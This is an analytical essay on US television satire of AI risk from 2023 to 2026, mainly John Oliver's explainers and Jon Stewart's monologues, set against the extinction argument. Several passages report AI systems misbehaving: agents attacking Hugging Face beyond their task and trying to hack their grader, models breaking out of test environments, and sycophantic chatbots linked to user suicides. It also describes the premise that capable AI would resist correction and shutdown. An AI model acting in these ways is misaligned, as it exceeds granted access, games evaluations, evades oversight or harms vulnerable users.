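# Television comedy and satire about the dangers of AI, 2023 to 2026

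## The shows, the argument about extinction and the ways a joke can treat it

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, American television comedians have often joked about artificial intelligence (AI). Their subjects have included students who cheat with chatbots, faked videos of politicians, disappearing jobs and software that flatters its users. They have also joked about the claim, made by some of the people who build AI, that it could kill everyone.

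Jokes on popular shows might make the claim about extinction familiar enough for an ordinary viewer to bring up at dinner, or they might teach viewers that only cranks believe it. A comedian with one slot a week also has to choose which of AI's harms to mock, and will leave most of them out.

Most of the material comes from four programmes. *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver*, on HBO since 2014, is a weekly half-hour built around an explainer segment, which is a long, researched, scripted comedy piece on one subject. *The Daily Show*, on Comedy Central since 1996, parodies a nightly newscast. It opens with a monologue, in which the host tells scripted jokes between news clips, and usually ends with an interview. Jon Stewart hosted it from 1999 to 2015 and returned in 2024 to host the Monday edition. *Saturday Night Live*, on NBC since 1975, is a live sketch show whose cast impersonates people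 in the news. *South Park*, a Comedy Central cartoon by Trey Parker and Matt Stone, has followed a group of foul-mouthed Colorado schoolboys since 1997. Its makers have often finished an episode in under a week, which lets them base plots on recent news.

Each show's format limits how it can present an argument. Oliver can spend twenty minutes laying one out. A sketch lasts a few minutes and needs somebody the audience recognises, so it tends to focus on famous people rather than a chain of reasoning. A cartoon has to turn the claim into something that happens to a character.

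### The extinction argument

The extinction argument holds that AI more capable than people could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. Its supporters don't all put it the same way, but most versions need four premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every mental task (the usual word is superintelligence), and they may succeed, perhaps soon.
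2. Nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem.
3. A capable system with other goals would have reason to resist correction and to gather money, computers and influence, because those things help with almost any goal.
4. A system far more capable than people could win the resulting conflict, and people might not survive it.

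If all four premises hold, building such a system carries a real chance of ending human life, or of leaving people alive with no say over their future. The argument doesn't depend on the machine hating people, being conscious or having a body. This matters for comedy because the usual images of AI doom (red eyes, metal skeletons, robot armies) come from films and illustrate none of the premises.

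The evidence for the four premises is uneven. On the first, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process the field calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and competes with OpenAI. Insiders concede much of the second premise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, as writing that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

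Until July 2026, the third premise rested almost entirely on theory. That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents went after targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But this looks like a small case of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or correct. The agents took access nobody had given them because it was useful, which is roughly what the premise predicts.

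Sceptics doubt that the pattern extends to a general drive for power. In the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) discussed whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power at all. His guest, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, thinks the case for AI doom deserves much more scrutiny. A defender would answer that the premise doesn't require such a desire, only a system that recognises that power is useful. That seems to be the right reading of the premise, but it doesn't establish that real systems will behave this way.

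Nobody can test the fourth premise in advance. Even Amodei's near-term fear falls far short of it. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Killing everyone would take a much stronger system than any he describes, so the fourth premise depends heavily on the first.

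All of this was already public before 2026, and a comedy writer could have found the argument in plain English at any point in the period. In May 2023 hundreds of technology leaders and scientists, including Amodei, signed a 22-word statement, printed in full by Michigan Public (2023), that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report on Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who said that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

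### Present harms and the hype criticism

Most AI comedy is about present harms rather than extinction. These are the harms AI already causes or is starting to cause: biased decisions, lost jobs, bad advice, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, sound or images of a person. They suit television because a host can show a clip of the harm without relying on assumptions about the future.

Some people go further and argue that present harms should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, accepted that highly capable AI might pose extreme risks but judged other AI harms more urgent while researchers have limited resources. A comedian can share this view about priorities without thinking the extinction argument silly, although the two attitudes are easy to confuse on air. The line between present and future harms has also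 blurred since the summer of 2026, because an AI that breaks into another company's computers does harm now and also provides evidence for the third premise.

The hype criticism holds that companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products' power or to distract from present harms. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported an early form of the complaint, that industry leaders play up the threat to make themselves sound both all-powerful and responsible. This suits satirists because it turns an abstract dispute into a familiar comic type, the salesman who is frightened of his own stock. However, a warning can be both self-serving and correct, so a joke about the salesman's motives doesn't show whether the four premises are true.

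### Four things a joke can do with a claim

A joke that makes fun of AI doom can treat a claim in at least four quite different ways. The example given here for each is invented.

- It can state the claim, passing it on accurately without settling whether it is true: "A researcher quit because he thinks his company's product could kill everyone, and they still made him hand back the lanyard."
- It can accept the claim, so that the laugh depends on its being true: "The experts give us ten years, so I went for the thirty-year mortgage."
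- It can belittle the claim: "I'll fear the rise of the machines when my printer can find the wifi."
- It can belittle the person making the claim: "He announces the apocalypse like a boy reminding the teacher about homework."

Jokes can be roughly sorted by what the audience has to go along with in order to laugh. For the mortgage line, it is the ten years. For the printer line, it is the idea that today's clumsy gadgets are a guide to future AI, which makes the joke a (bad) argument against the first premise. The homework line depends on nothing about AI and would work just as well on a man warning about asbestos. Mocking the person who gives a warning therefore doesn't logically weaken the warning, but it would take experiments to find out whether viewers keep the two apart.

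Real material is harder to classify than these one-liners. A monologue can spend a minute stating the claim fairly, then end by mocking the haircut of the man who made it. A performer can also make an accurate sentence sound ridiculous by the voice they read it in. And a single joke can accept that AI will take people's jobs in order to belittle the idea that it will kill them.

### September 2026

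Television comedy and satire about the dangers of AI were most active in the autumn of 2026, after three weeks in which the argument about extinction became a leading issue in American politics. Two announcements over the summer had prepared the way for this. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had said about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems.

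On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan's report, he said OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they thought no rival would be as responsible. The criticism that such warnings are hype meant to raise a company's valuation is harder to apply to him, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Jon Stewart later interviewed him.

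Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, wrote that people there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent over the next ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan compared his estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was about humans losing control of it. Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming because it covers only ten years, while the survey's questions had no deadline. All these numbers are personal judgements, since there are no past cases from which to calculate them. In the episode with Pinker, Shermer asked where such numbers come from.

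Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), a *Fortune* reporter who complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and with no idea what to do. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with two earlier warnings that spread far less, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 (about 1 million). The argument had hardly changed, but the audience had turned during 2026 against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

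Both explanations make satire harder to judge. Jokes on television could contribute to a cascade like any other repetition. But within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell". Comedians were one channel among many that autumn, so any rise in the argument's familiarity can't simply be credited to them.

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He called for slower progress in AI's capabilities but said he did not mean a halt to training. His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the pauses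 proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing progress that same weekend. Amodei was asking for restraint while running one of the fastest-moving AI companies, and *Saturday Night Live* impersonated him in 2026.

President Donald Trump answered on Monday 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) collected posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Another post, reproduced in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), presented him as the "Hoax Buster", refuting the notion that robots would march into American cities. This is a textbook case of belittling a claim by a method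 common in comedy. He replaced the argument with a cruder version in which robots march, which none of the four premises requires. He also attacked the people making the argument, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, judged that he had recast the whole debate in personal terms. Trump had some support inside the industry from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has described the risks as overblown. Trump phoned Huang that Monday during a podcast recording, and Huang put him on speaker, where the two agreed about the risks.

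Television news meanwhile covered the question without jokes. On 27 September, CBS News ran *AI risks*, a segment whose full title includes the question of whether AI will "really kill us all". The correspondent David Pogue interviewed three people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, about AI that improves itself. He then asked Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI programme, whether to take the declarations seriously.

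Two days later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted six corporate signatories and listed its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and to work to keep their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Trump had thus signed a document about AI misbehaviour fifteen days after his "hoax" posts. He called it "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies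 police themselves, whereas Amodei, who attended, had asked for a slowdown. Trump then took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with chief executives standing in a row behind him. The same day he told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, between the posts and the accord, gives some idea of what comedians' audiences thought about AI. The Straits Times reported that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. "Serious harm to society" is much vaguer than extinction, and a person could give both answers while thinking only of jobs and electricity bills.

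## The researched explainer: John Oliver on AI

John Oliver has devoted three main segments to AI since ChatGPT appeared: one on the technology as a whole in February 2023, one on AI slop (cheaply mass-produced AI images, video or text made to attract clicks) in June 2025, and one on chatbots in April 2026. *Last Week Tonight* broadcast 111 episodes between February 2023 and November 2026, so AI was the main subject of fewer than 3 percent of them. Main segments are long, though. The San Francisco news site SFist timed the first one on AI at 28 minutes, longer than a network sitcom episode without advertisements.

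Oliver developed this form after his show had begun. In an interview with The Ringer (2026), he described the seventh episode, on immigration, as a big lesson. It had felt unsatisfying, and he and his staff realised that they had made little more than "a slightly long Daily Show segment". The later explainers have room for definitions, counterexamples and a proposal for a law, which a monologue has to skip.

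### The segment of February 2023

Oliver talked for several minutes on 26 February 2023 before he reached any danger. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Artificial Intelligence*, he began with a robot patient for training therapists, which says that it hates taking the bus and then that it is gay. He moved on to ChatGPT, which was three months old and had an estimated 100 million monthly users. He played clips of reporters who each revealed that ChatGPT had written the words they had just read out. He also played a rap about cats in the style of Eminem and thought it was pretty good, although he couldn't see why anyone would rhyme "house" with "spouse" when "mouse" was available.

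Oliver's examples then got gradually worse. In an informal poll at Stanford, 5 percent of students said they had handed in ChatGPT's writing with little or no editing. Officials at Vanderbilt University had used ChatGPT to write a consoling email after a mass shooting at another university, and had to apologise. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, had published a conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Roose lost sleep over it. Oliver imagined the same thing happening to a reviewer of office equipment, whose new printer "only occasionally cries out to the heavens for salvation".

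Oliver then spent two sentences on extinction. He said some people had "already jumped to worrying about 'The AI Apocalypse'" and were asking "whether this ends with the robots destroying us all", but that "other, more immediate dangers, and opportunities" needed discussing first.

Oliver takes the view about priorities that Brookings would later defend. He doesn't call the fear silly, but his wording hints that it is. He says the worriers have "jumped" to their conclusion, and he describes their fear as one of robots. He says other risks are closer but gives no reason to think this one is small. A viewer new to the subject would learn that the claim exists and that sensible people are focused on other problems.

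Oliver came closest to the substance of the extinction argument a few minutes later, when he divided AI into narrow and general. Narrow AI performs one specific task or a few related ones. General AI, like the talking assistants in the films *Iron Man* and *Her*, behaves intelligently across a range of mental tasks. He said that all AI then in use was narrow. Some scientists thought general AI was unlikely for a decade or longer, and others doubted that it would ever arrive. So if a chatbot insists that it wants to be alive, he said, "it's just generating text. It's not self-aware. Yet."

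This was a reasonable response to Roose's unsettling conversation with a chatbot, since its statements about wanting freedom are weak evidence that it wants anything. But it had two faults as a guide to the larger risk. The definition of narrow AI already fit poorly, because Oliver had just shown one program writing news copy, school essays, jokes and rap lyrics. He also treated self-awareness as the threshold to watch, although the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on machines being conscious. He raised general AI to say that it hadn't arrived, and didn't discuss what might happen if it did.

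The middle of the segment is more favorable to AI than the segment's reputation suggests. Oliver explained deep learning, in which a program gets little instruction and a lot of data and in effect teaches itself, using the example of a system that learned the Atari game Breakout. Researchers told it only to win. After 300 games it played better than a person, and after 500 it had learned on its own to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball round the top. Oliver praised software that detects early Parkinson's disease in voices and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. He was fairly calm about jobs and showed an expert saying that AI would "affect" lawyers more than replace them. He was harder on the makers of image generators, who had trained them on artists' work without permission. One artist had searched a training database and found private photographs from her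 medical record.

Oliver then turned to what he called the "black box" problem. When a program teaches itself and its workings aren't visible, even its engineers may be unable to explain its results. He compared it to a factory that makes Slim Jims, the American dried-meat snack. Everyone knows what goes in, which he described in disgusting detail, and what comes out, but not what happens in between. The same Bing chatbot had told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and when Roose asked Microsoft why, the company didn't know.

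### How the pattern works: résumés and Jared

Oliver's explainers tend to move from a news clip to a plain explanation, then to something absurd, then to a demand. The passage on hiring software clearly follows this pattern, although he spreads the steps across the segment, with a long stretch on other subjects in between.

1. **The clip.** The chief executive of the job site ZipRecruiter, who estimates that algorithms read at least three-quarters of the résumés submitted for American jobs, tells applicants to stop using fancy templates. The résumé only has to be comprehensible to the software.
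2. **The explanation.** Vendors say their software reduces human bias. But it learns what a "good hire" is from past decisions, including racist and sexist ones, and repeats them. An experimental tool at Amazon taught itself to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".
3. **The absurdity.** Another company found that its algorithm had settled on two best predictors of job performance: being called Jared, and having played lacrosse in high school.
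4. **The demand.** An attorney says in a second clip that much of this software is probably illegal, but that existing law makes it impossible to prove. Oliver agrees that somebody should deal with the bias, unless we want companies staffed entirely by Jareds who played lacrosse.

The joke about Jared helps Oliver's argument. Oliver didn't have to invent Jared, who gives viewers a man to picture for a statistical point, that software trained on old choices will repeat them. When Oliver reaches his demand, he only has to repeat the name. Other jokes in the passage don't support the argument. After the first clip, he plans to put a photograph of a semi-nude computer on his own résumé for the day his "business daddy" cancels the show. He was still using that nickname for HBO's owners in September 2026, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *John Oliver Calls Out David Ellison for Having 'Literal Business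 Daddy'*.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face-analysis software, appears in the part about who is missing from the data. Oliver introduced her work and then played a news report that featured her. A voice in the report explains that pedestrian tracking for self-driving cars was less accurate on people with darker skin. Buolamwini then says that when she examined some of the most consequential data sets in her field, most of the people in them were men and most had lighter skin. She calls this "pale male data". Oliver found the phrase hilarious and said it sounded like an AI's description of his show. Unusually, the expert supplies the joke here, and it doesn't distort her finding because it simply describes it. MIT Media Lab (2023), where Buolamwini had studied, noted the appearance in two sentences without assessing the segment. Facial recognition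 gets only a passing mention, as something a phone does, but Oliver had already devoted a main segment to it and the company Clearview AI in June 2020.

Toward the end of the segment, Oliver argued that AI systems should be "explainable", so that people can find out how and why a program reached its answer, and that governments may have to force companies to open them up. He also pointed to rules the European Union was then drafting, which sorted uses of AI by risk. Systems used in employment or public services, or where life and health were at stake, would have to meet requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity before anyone could sell them. He called the rules a good start. He closed by worrying that, without care, AI could hurt the underprivileged, enrich the powerful and widen the gap between them.

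### "Stupid, in ways we can't always predict"

Shortly before those requests, Oliver summed up the segment by saying that the problem with AI "right now" was that it was "stupid, in ways we can't always predict", not that it was smart.

Some of his cases fit this very well. Others, from the same half-hour, don't.

| Case in the segment | What happened | Is stupidity the problem? |
| --- | --- | --- |
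| Skin-cancer detector | It took rulers for a sign of cancer, because doctors' photographs of malignant growths often include one | Yes |
| Self-driving Uber, 2018 | It killed a woman it never classed as a pedestrian, since she was crossing away from a crosswalk | Yes |
| Invented Belgian philosopher | A chatbot wrote a confident biography of a man who never existed | Yes |
| Hiring software told to ignore race or gender | It found workarounds and reached the same result | Not really |
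| Image generators | They competed with the artists whose work had trained them | No |
| Deepfakes | They can spread abuse and misinformation | No, better fakes do more damage |
| Breakout | The program found a winning trick nobody had taught it | The reverse |

So the line explains accidents, where a program misreads the world, but it explains poorly the harms that depend on the program being good at something. A deepfake does harm only if it fools someone, and an image generator threatens an illustrator's income only if it draws well enough. The hiring case is the most interesting of the seven because it has the same structure as the extinction argument, on a small scale. People gave a system a goal and tried to correct it with a rule, and the system got around the rule. It could do that without understanding anything, but calling it stupid doesn't explain why the rule failed.

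Oliver did limit his claim to "right now", and in February 2023 he was mostly right. The chatbots of the time could embarrass a company or mislead a student, but they couldn't do much in the world on their own. He was also speaking three months before the 22-word statement on extinction, so he wasn't dismissing anything like an industry consensus. He also warned that these were only the problems people could foresee, and pointed out that nobody had launched Facebook expecting it to contribute to genocide.

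By late 2026 the first half of the line had aged badly. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July in a way that stupid systems couldn't have. AI was also helping to build its own successors, so the reassurance that everything in use was narrow had stopped being true well within the decade that the more cautious scientists Oliver cited had allowed. The second half has held up much better, because without the word "stupid" the sentence describes the summer of 2026 quite well.

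Oliver's demand for explainable systems has also become more compelling. He wanted them mainly so that rejected job applicants could find out why they were turned down. But if nobody can see how a system reaches its answers, it's also hard to check what goals it has picked up in training, which is central to the alignment problem. The segment covered programs that teach themselves, makers who can't explain them, and corrections that go wrong, but Oliver never connected these to the prospect of much more capable AI.

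About 520,000 people in the United States watched the broadcast, the largest audience of the show's 2023 season. That figure excludes streaming and the free version on YouTube, so the total was higher. Early press reactions were friendly but differed on its message. *John Oliver Nails It on AI*, in the engineering trade magazine Design News, praised a non-technical show for getting AI right, "even the scary parts". SFist enjoyed it as a rant against overhyped products, and took its point to be that artificial intelligence is more artificial than intelligent. These are only two reactions, but SFist's shows how easily viewers could hear Oliver call AI "stupid" and conclude that it was nothing to worry about, which he hadn't said.

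### What Stephen Hawking had told him in 2014

Nine years earlier, on 15 June 2014 (Salon, 2014), Oliver interviewed the physicist Stephen Hawking, who made the case Oliver later set aside. The interview was the first instalment of a series, "Great Minds: People Who Think Good", and was part of the immigration episode whose main segment had left Oliver unsatisfied.

Oliver read out a line from a recent newspaper article by Hawking, which said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He asked whether that was a scientific argument or a pitch for a film. Hawking replied that AI could be a real danger in the not-too-distant future. Raw Story's *That time Stephen Hawking hilariously explained killer robots to John Oliver* (2018) quotes him as saying, "It could design improvements to itself and outsmart us all." Hawking was describing recursive self-improvement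 on a comedy show more than eight years before ChatGPT's release.

Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot. "You would lose," said Hawking. In the extended version, subtitled in full on Amara as *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver (HBO): Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Oliver then suggested unplugging the machine. Hawking answered with a story similar to one the science-fiction writer Fredric Brown published in 1954. In Hawking's version, scientists build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. "There is now," it replies, and lightning strikes the plug so nobody can turn it off. Oliver called it the most terrifying story he had ever heard.

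The exchange covers a surprising amount of the extinction argument in under two minutes. Hawking describes machines that outdo people and a conflict that people lose, and his story about the plug at least raises the question of whether anyone could switch such a machine off. In the story a thunderbolt prevents it, whereas in the actual argument a capable system would have its own reasons to avoid being shut down. Viewers therefore hear the conclusion without the reasoning. Still, the jokes all support that conclusion, because Oliver plays the fool, raises the objections an ordinary sceptic would raise, and loses each time to a man famous for his intelligence.

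Oliver couldn't easily have done this in 2023. An interviewer can get things wrong, but audiences have to trust the narrator of an explainer, and as narrator Oliver had to decide how much of his half-hour a speculative danger deserved. He also had more material. In 2014 there were hardly any AI products to be angry about, so the end of the world was the most interesting thing to ask about. By 2023 he had footage of a car, a hiring tool and a search engine that produced declarations of love. The Hawking episode drew about 910,000 viewers on HBO, far more than the explainer, though television audiences had generally shrunk in between.

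### AI slop and the cabbage man

Oliver's segment of 22 June 2025 was about AI slop. Paste's *Late Night Last Week* (2025) called it easily one of the season's best main pieces. Oliver conceded that some slop was fun to watch and that it made good money for a few creators and the businesses that encourage them. According to TheWrap's *John Oliver Commissions Real Artist to Carve AI Slop Image*, he objected that some of it was potentially very dangerous and that all of it depended on training with real artists' work.

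Oliver illustrated the second point with Michael Jones, who carves large, lifelike animals with a chainsaw. A picture of Jones's work had set off a fashion for AI-generated images of people posing beside similar carvings that they claimed to have made. Oliver said he had no big fix for this, "or indeed, any of it", but he did have "a petty way to respond". He walked over to a wooden statue of a muscular man made of cabbage, based on an AI image that had amused him. (In 2022 he had held a mock wedding with a real cabbage after seeing AI pictures of himself romancing one.) The show had commissioned Jones to carve the statue and flown him in to stand next to it.

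The stunt reverses the theft, since a real artist copied a machine's picture and was paid for it. It also departs from the usual pattern. The 2023 segment had ended with a request to governments, but this one ended with the statue instead of a demand. Oliver signed off by celebrating "the destruction of our shared objective reality" and announcing, in stronger language, that everyone was doomed. The stunt helped one carver, but Oliver seemed to know that it did nothing about the danger he had rated as more serious, that people will lose the ability to tell what is real.

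No rating for that night has been published. Those 2025 episodes that have one drew between about 240,000 and 340,000 viewers on HBO.

### Chatbots, April 2026

When Oliver returned to AI at length on 26 April 2026, he no longer treated it mainly as a puzzle but as a product that companies had released too early. He said that chatbots "were rushed to market with very little consideration for the consequences". His best evidence came from Noam Shazeer of Character.AI, which makes AI companions and faces several lawsuits after the suicides of teenagers who had grown attached to its chatbots. Landymore's *John Oliver Just Took the AI Industry Behind a Shed* quotes Shazeer as saying in 2023 that AI could explode in popularity at once, "not like in five years when we solve all the problems". Oliver said this sounded like a failed slogan for the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937. Military.com's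 *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026) reports that he also compared chatbots to the earliest days of aviation, when enthusiasm ran ahead of safety, and said they had "the weakest guardrails".

Oliver's examples ranged from silly to dreadful. TView's *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* lists chatbots that flirted with users unprompted and encouraged people to open a café serving soggy cereal. The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots* describes a man who came to believe, with a chatbot's help, that he had created a new form of mathematics. Oliver then discussed people who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, including Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT. He played a clip in which OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted "very problematic parasocial relationships" with AI and trusted society to work out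 new guardrails. Oliver paraphrased him as saying that he had made "a dangerous suicide bot" and was leaving it to everybody else to make it safe.

The soggy cereal café and the deaths both involve sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user and agree with them. Sycophancy makes a bad business plan sound promising, and it can make a delusion or a despairing thought sound reasonable. The faults in the 2023 segment were errors, such as misreading a ruler, but this harm comes from something chatbots do well, which is pleasing the user. Philip Held, a psychologist, told Military.com that people with post-traumatic stress disorder tend to avoid whatever frightens them, so a chatbot that tells them it's fine to stay at home may be reinforcing the illness.

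Oliver's ideal remedy was to go back to 1990 and throw the companies into a volcano. Failing that, he wanted government to act, and he raised the possibility of suing companies for negligence. He called firms' claims that they are making their chatbots safer "a tacit admission" that the products weren't ready in the first place.

Jess Miers, a specialist in internet law, published the most detailed criticism of the segment at Techdirt (2026), faulting it partly for what Oliver left out. He cited a study in which one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental-health support, but omitted that more than 90 percent of them found the conversations helpful. He also didn't mention that newer models had become notably better at recognising suicidal intent and referring people to help. He quoted Alex Cardinell, the head of the AI companion company Nomi, on keeping its chatbots in character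 during a crisis, and implied that they never point users to crisis services, although Cardinell had said that they do when needed. Oliver also retold the story of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot whose creator's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and joked that she might have thought it was real. Nothing in the record suggests that she did, and Miers thinks she more likely wanted privacy.

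The omission about Nomi is the most serious of these because it gives viewers a wrong idea of what a named company does. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures whether young people felt helped. A product can help nearly everyone who uses it and still be dangerous to a few, and Oliver was talking about those few. A fair segment would have included the figure and explained its limits.

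Miers's objection to the "tacit admission" argument is stronger. If every safety improvement counts as proof that the earlier version should never have gone on sale, a company looks guilty whether it improves its product or not. Oliver didn't need the argument, since Shazeer's own words support the claim that his company launched first and meant to solve the problems later. Miers also objects that the segment treats suicide as having a single cause, when Raine had reportedly sought help before he turned to ChatGPT. She adds that every response to a suicidal user carries some risk; sending everyone to a hotline, for example, can feel like a dismissal.

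The specialists Military.com interviewed didn't review Oliver's segment, but their views on whether chatbots are ready were closer to his. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, said chatbots are "not ready to deliver care". Keita Franklin, formerly a senior adviser on suicide prevention at the Department of Veterans Affairs, worried about isolated veterans who turn only to a chatbot in a crisis. Franklin and Held both thought AI could still be useful alongside human care.

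None of the accounts of the segment mentions AI escaping control. Oliver's main complaint was that companies knew of serious problems, released their systems anyway and expected society to cope. Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of much the same thing when he resigned that September, except that he thought they were endangering everyone's lives and not just those of some users.

### Off the air, then on other subjects

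*Last Week Tonight* was off the air both times the extinction argument made the news. Hollywood's writers were on strike when the 22-word statement came out in May 2023, and the show didn't return until October. In 2026 it took a break after 23 August and came back on 20 September, twelve days after Coxon's resignation.

Oliver had more room than any other comedian to lay out the extinction argument premise by premise and say which premise he doubted, but he had not done so by the end of 2026's last episode. Scheduling doesn't explain this. He made eight more main segments between the break and the end of the season. The first was about the health insurer UnitedHealth, and the rest were about Brazil's election, the Secret Service, shortages of generic drugs, right-wing extremism, the midterm elections, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the immigration detention camp known as "Alligator Alcatraz".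 He can also work quickly. In September 2025 he made a main segment about the suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's talk show within days of the suspension. Perhaps he felt that he had dealt with AI in April, and an election was coming.

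## Jon Stewart's monologues and interviews, from lost jobs to loss of control

John Oliver did not cover AI in the autumn of 2026, but Jon Stewart did so repeatedly. Between 21 September and 30 November he brought it up in at least four of his Monday monologues on *The Daily Show* and interviewed Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Two and a half years earlier Stewart had worried mainly that AI would take people's jobs, but now he was talking about machines that might get out of control and wipe people out.

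The danger Stewart focused on shifted from lost jobs to loss of control, but his targets changed much less. In 2024 he criticized executives who overpromised and politicians who didn't understand AI well enough, and he was still criticizing both in November 2026.

### Cures, toast and the "tax of more people"

Stewart spent much of his 1 April 2024 show on AI, a subject Apple had not let him discuss on his previous programme, according to *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence* (Morris, 2024). The fullest account of the monologue is TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI ‘Bait and Switch’*. In a bait and switch, a shop advertises one thing and then sells the customer another.

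He began by saying that misinformation made with AI would make it harder to tell fact from fiction. He then joked that, luckily, the people in charge of AI had promised it would make everything much better, just like the internet and social media. He played clips of executives making these promises. When Google's Sundar Pichai ranked AI above fire and electricity, Stewart shouted an obscenity at fire twice and asked electricity what it was giggling at. Other speakers predicted that AI would deal with climate change and help scientists cure, prevent and manage every disease. Stewart mocked the odd way one of them talked by declaring complete trust in the speaker's "very human cadence".

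Stewart gave the executives the benefit of the doubt and asked what people were using AI for now. The next clip showed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Facebook's owner, boasting about an AI app that could help somebody make toast. Stewart replied that humans already knew how to make toast. He suggested that the executives get on with the diseases and the climate, "and we'll hold down the fort".

Earlier technologies had also promised a life without drudgery, he continued, but "the reality is they come for our jobs". AI's promoters say this won't happen again, but Stewart had found some who let slip that it would. One wanted to get more done "without the tax of more people". Stewart said people used to call this tax "employees". A man he compared to a Bond villain said much the same, and another seemed to regard losing employees as a selling point of AI. Promoters also said that the "prompt engineer",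 a new job writing instructions for AI systems, would be essential. Stewart mocked this person as "text question guy" and argued that AI could easily replace him too.

The remaining clips showed elected officials revealing how little they knew about the technology, followed by six presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Joe Biden, promising over some thirty years that workers who lost their jobs to technology could simply retrain to work on it. Stewart concluded that globalisation, industrialisation and AI all followed the same pattern, and that a familiar way of life was "no match for the promise of more profits and new markets".

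### What a cut between two clips can prove

Stewart argued mostly through the order of his clips. He would show an executive making a large promise, pretend to believe it, and ask an innocent question. The next clip would answer the question in a way that made the promise look silly, and Stewart would add a short joke about the contrast. Viewers drew the conclusion themselves, and nobody could accuse Stewart of putting words in an executive's mouth. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story* counts this among the programme's strengths and says that after a montage of chief executives praising AI he "barely needs to add a joke".

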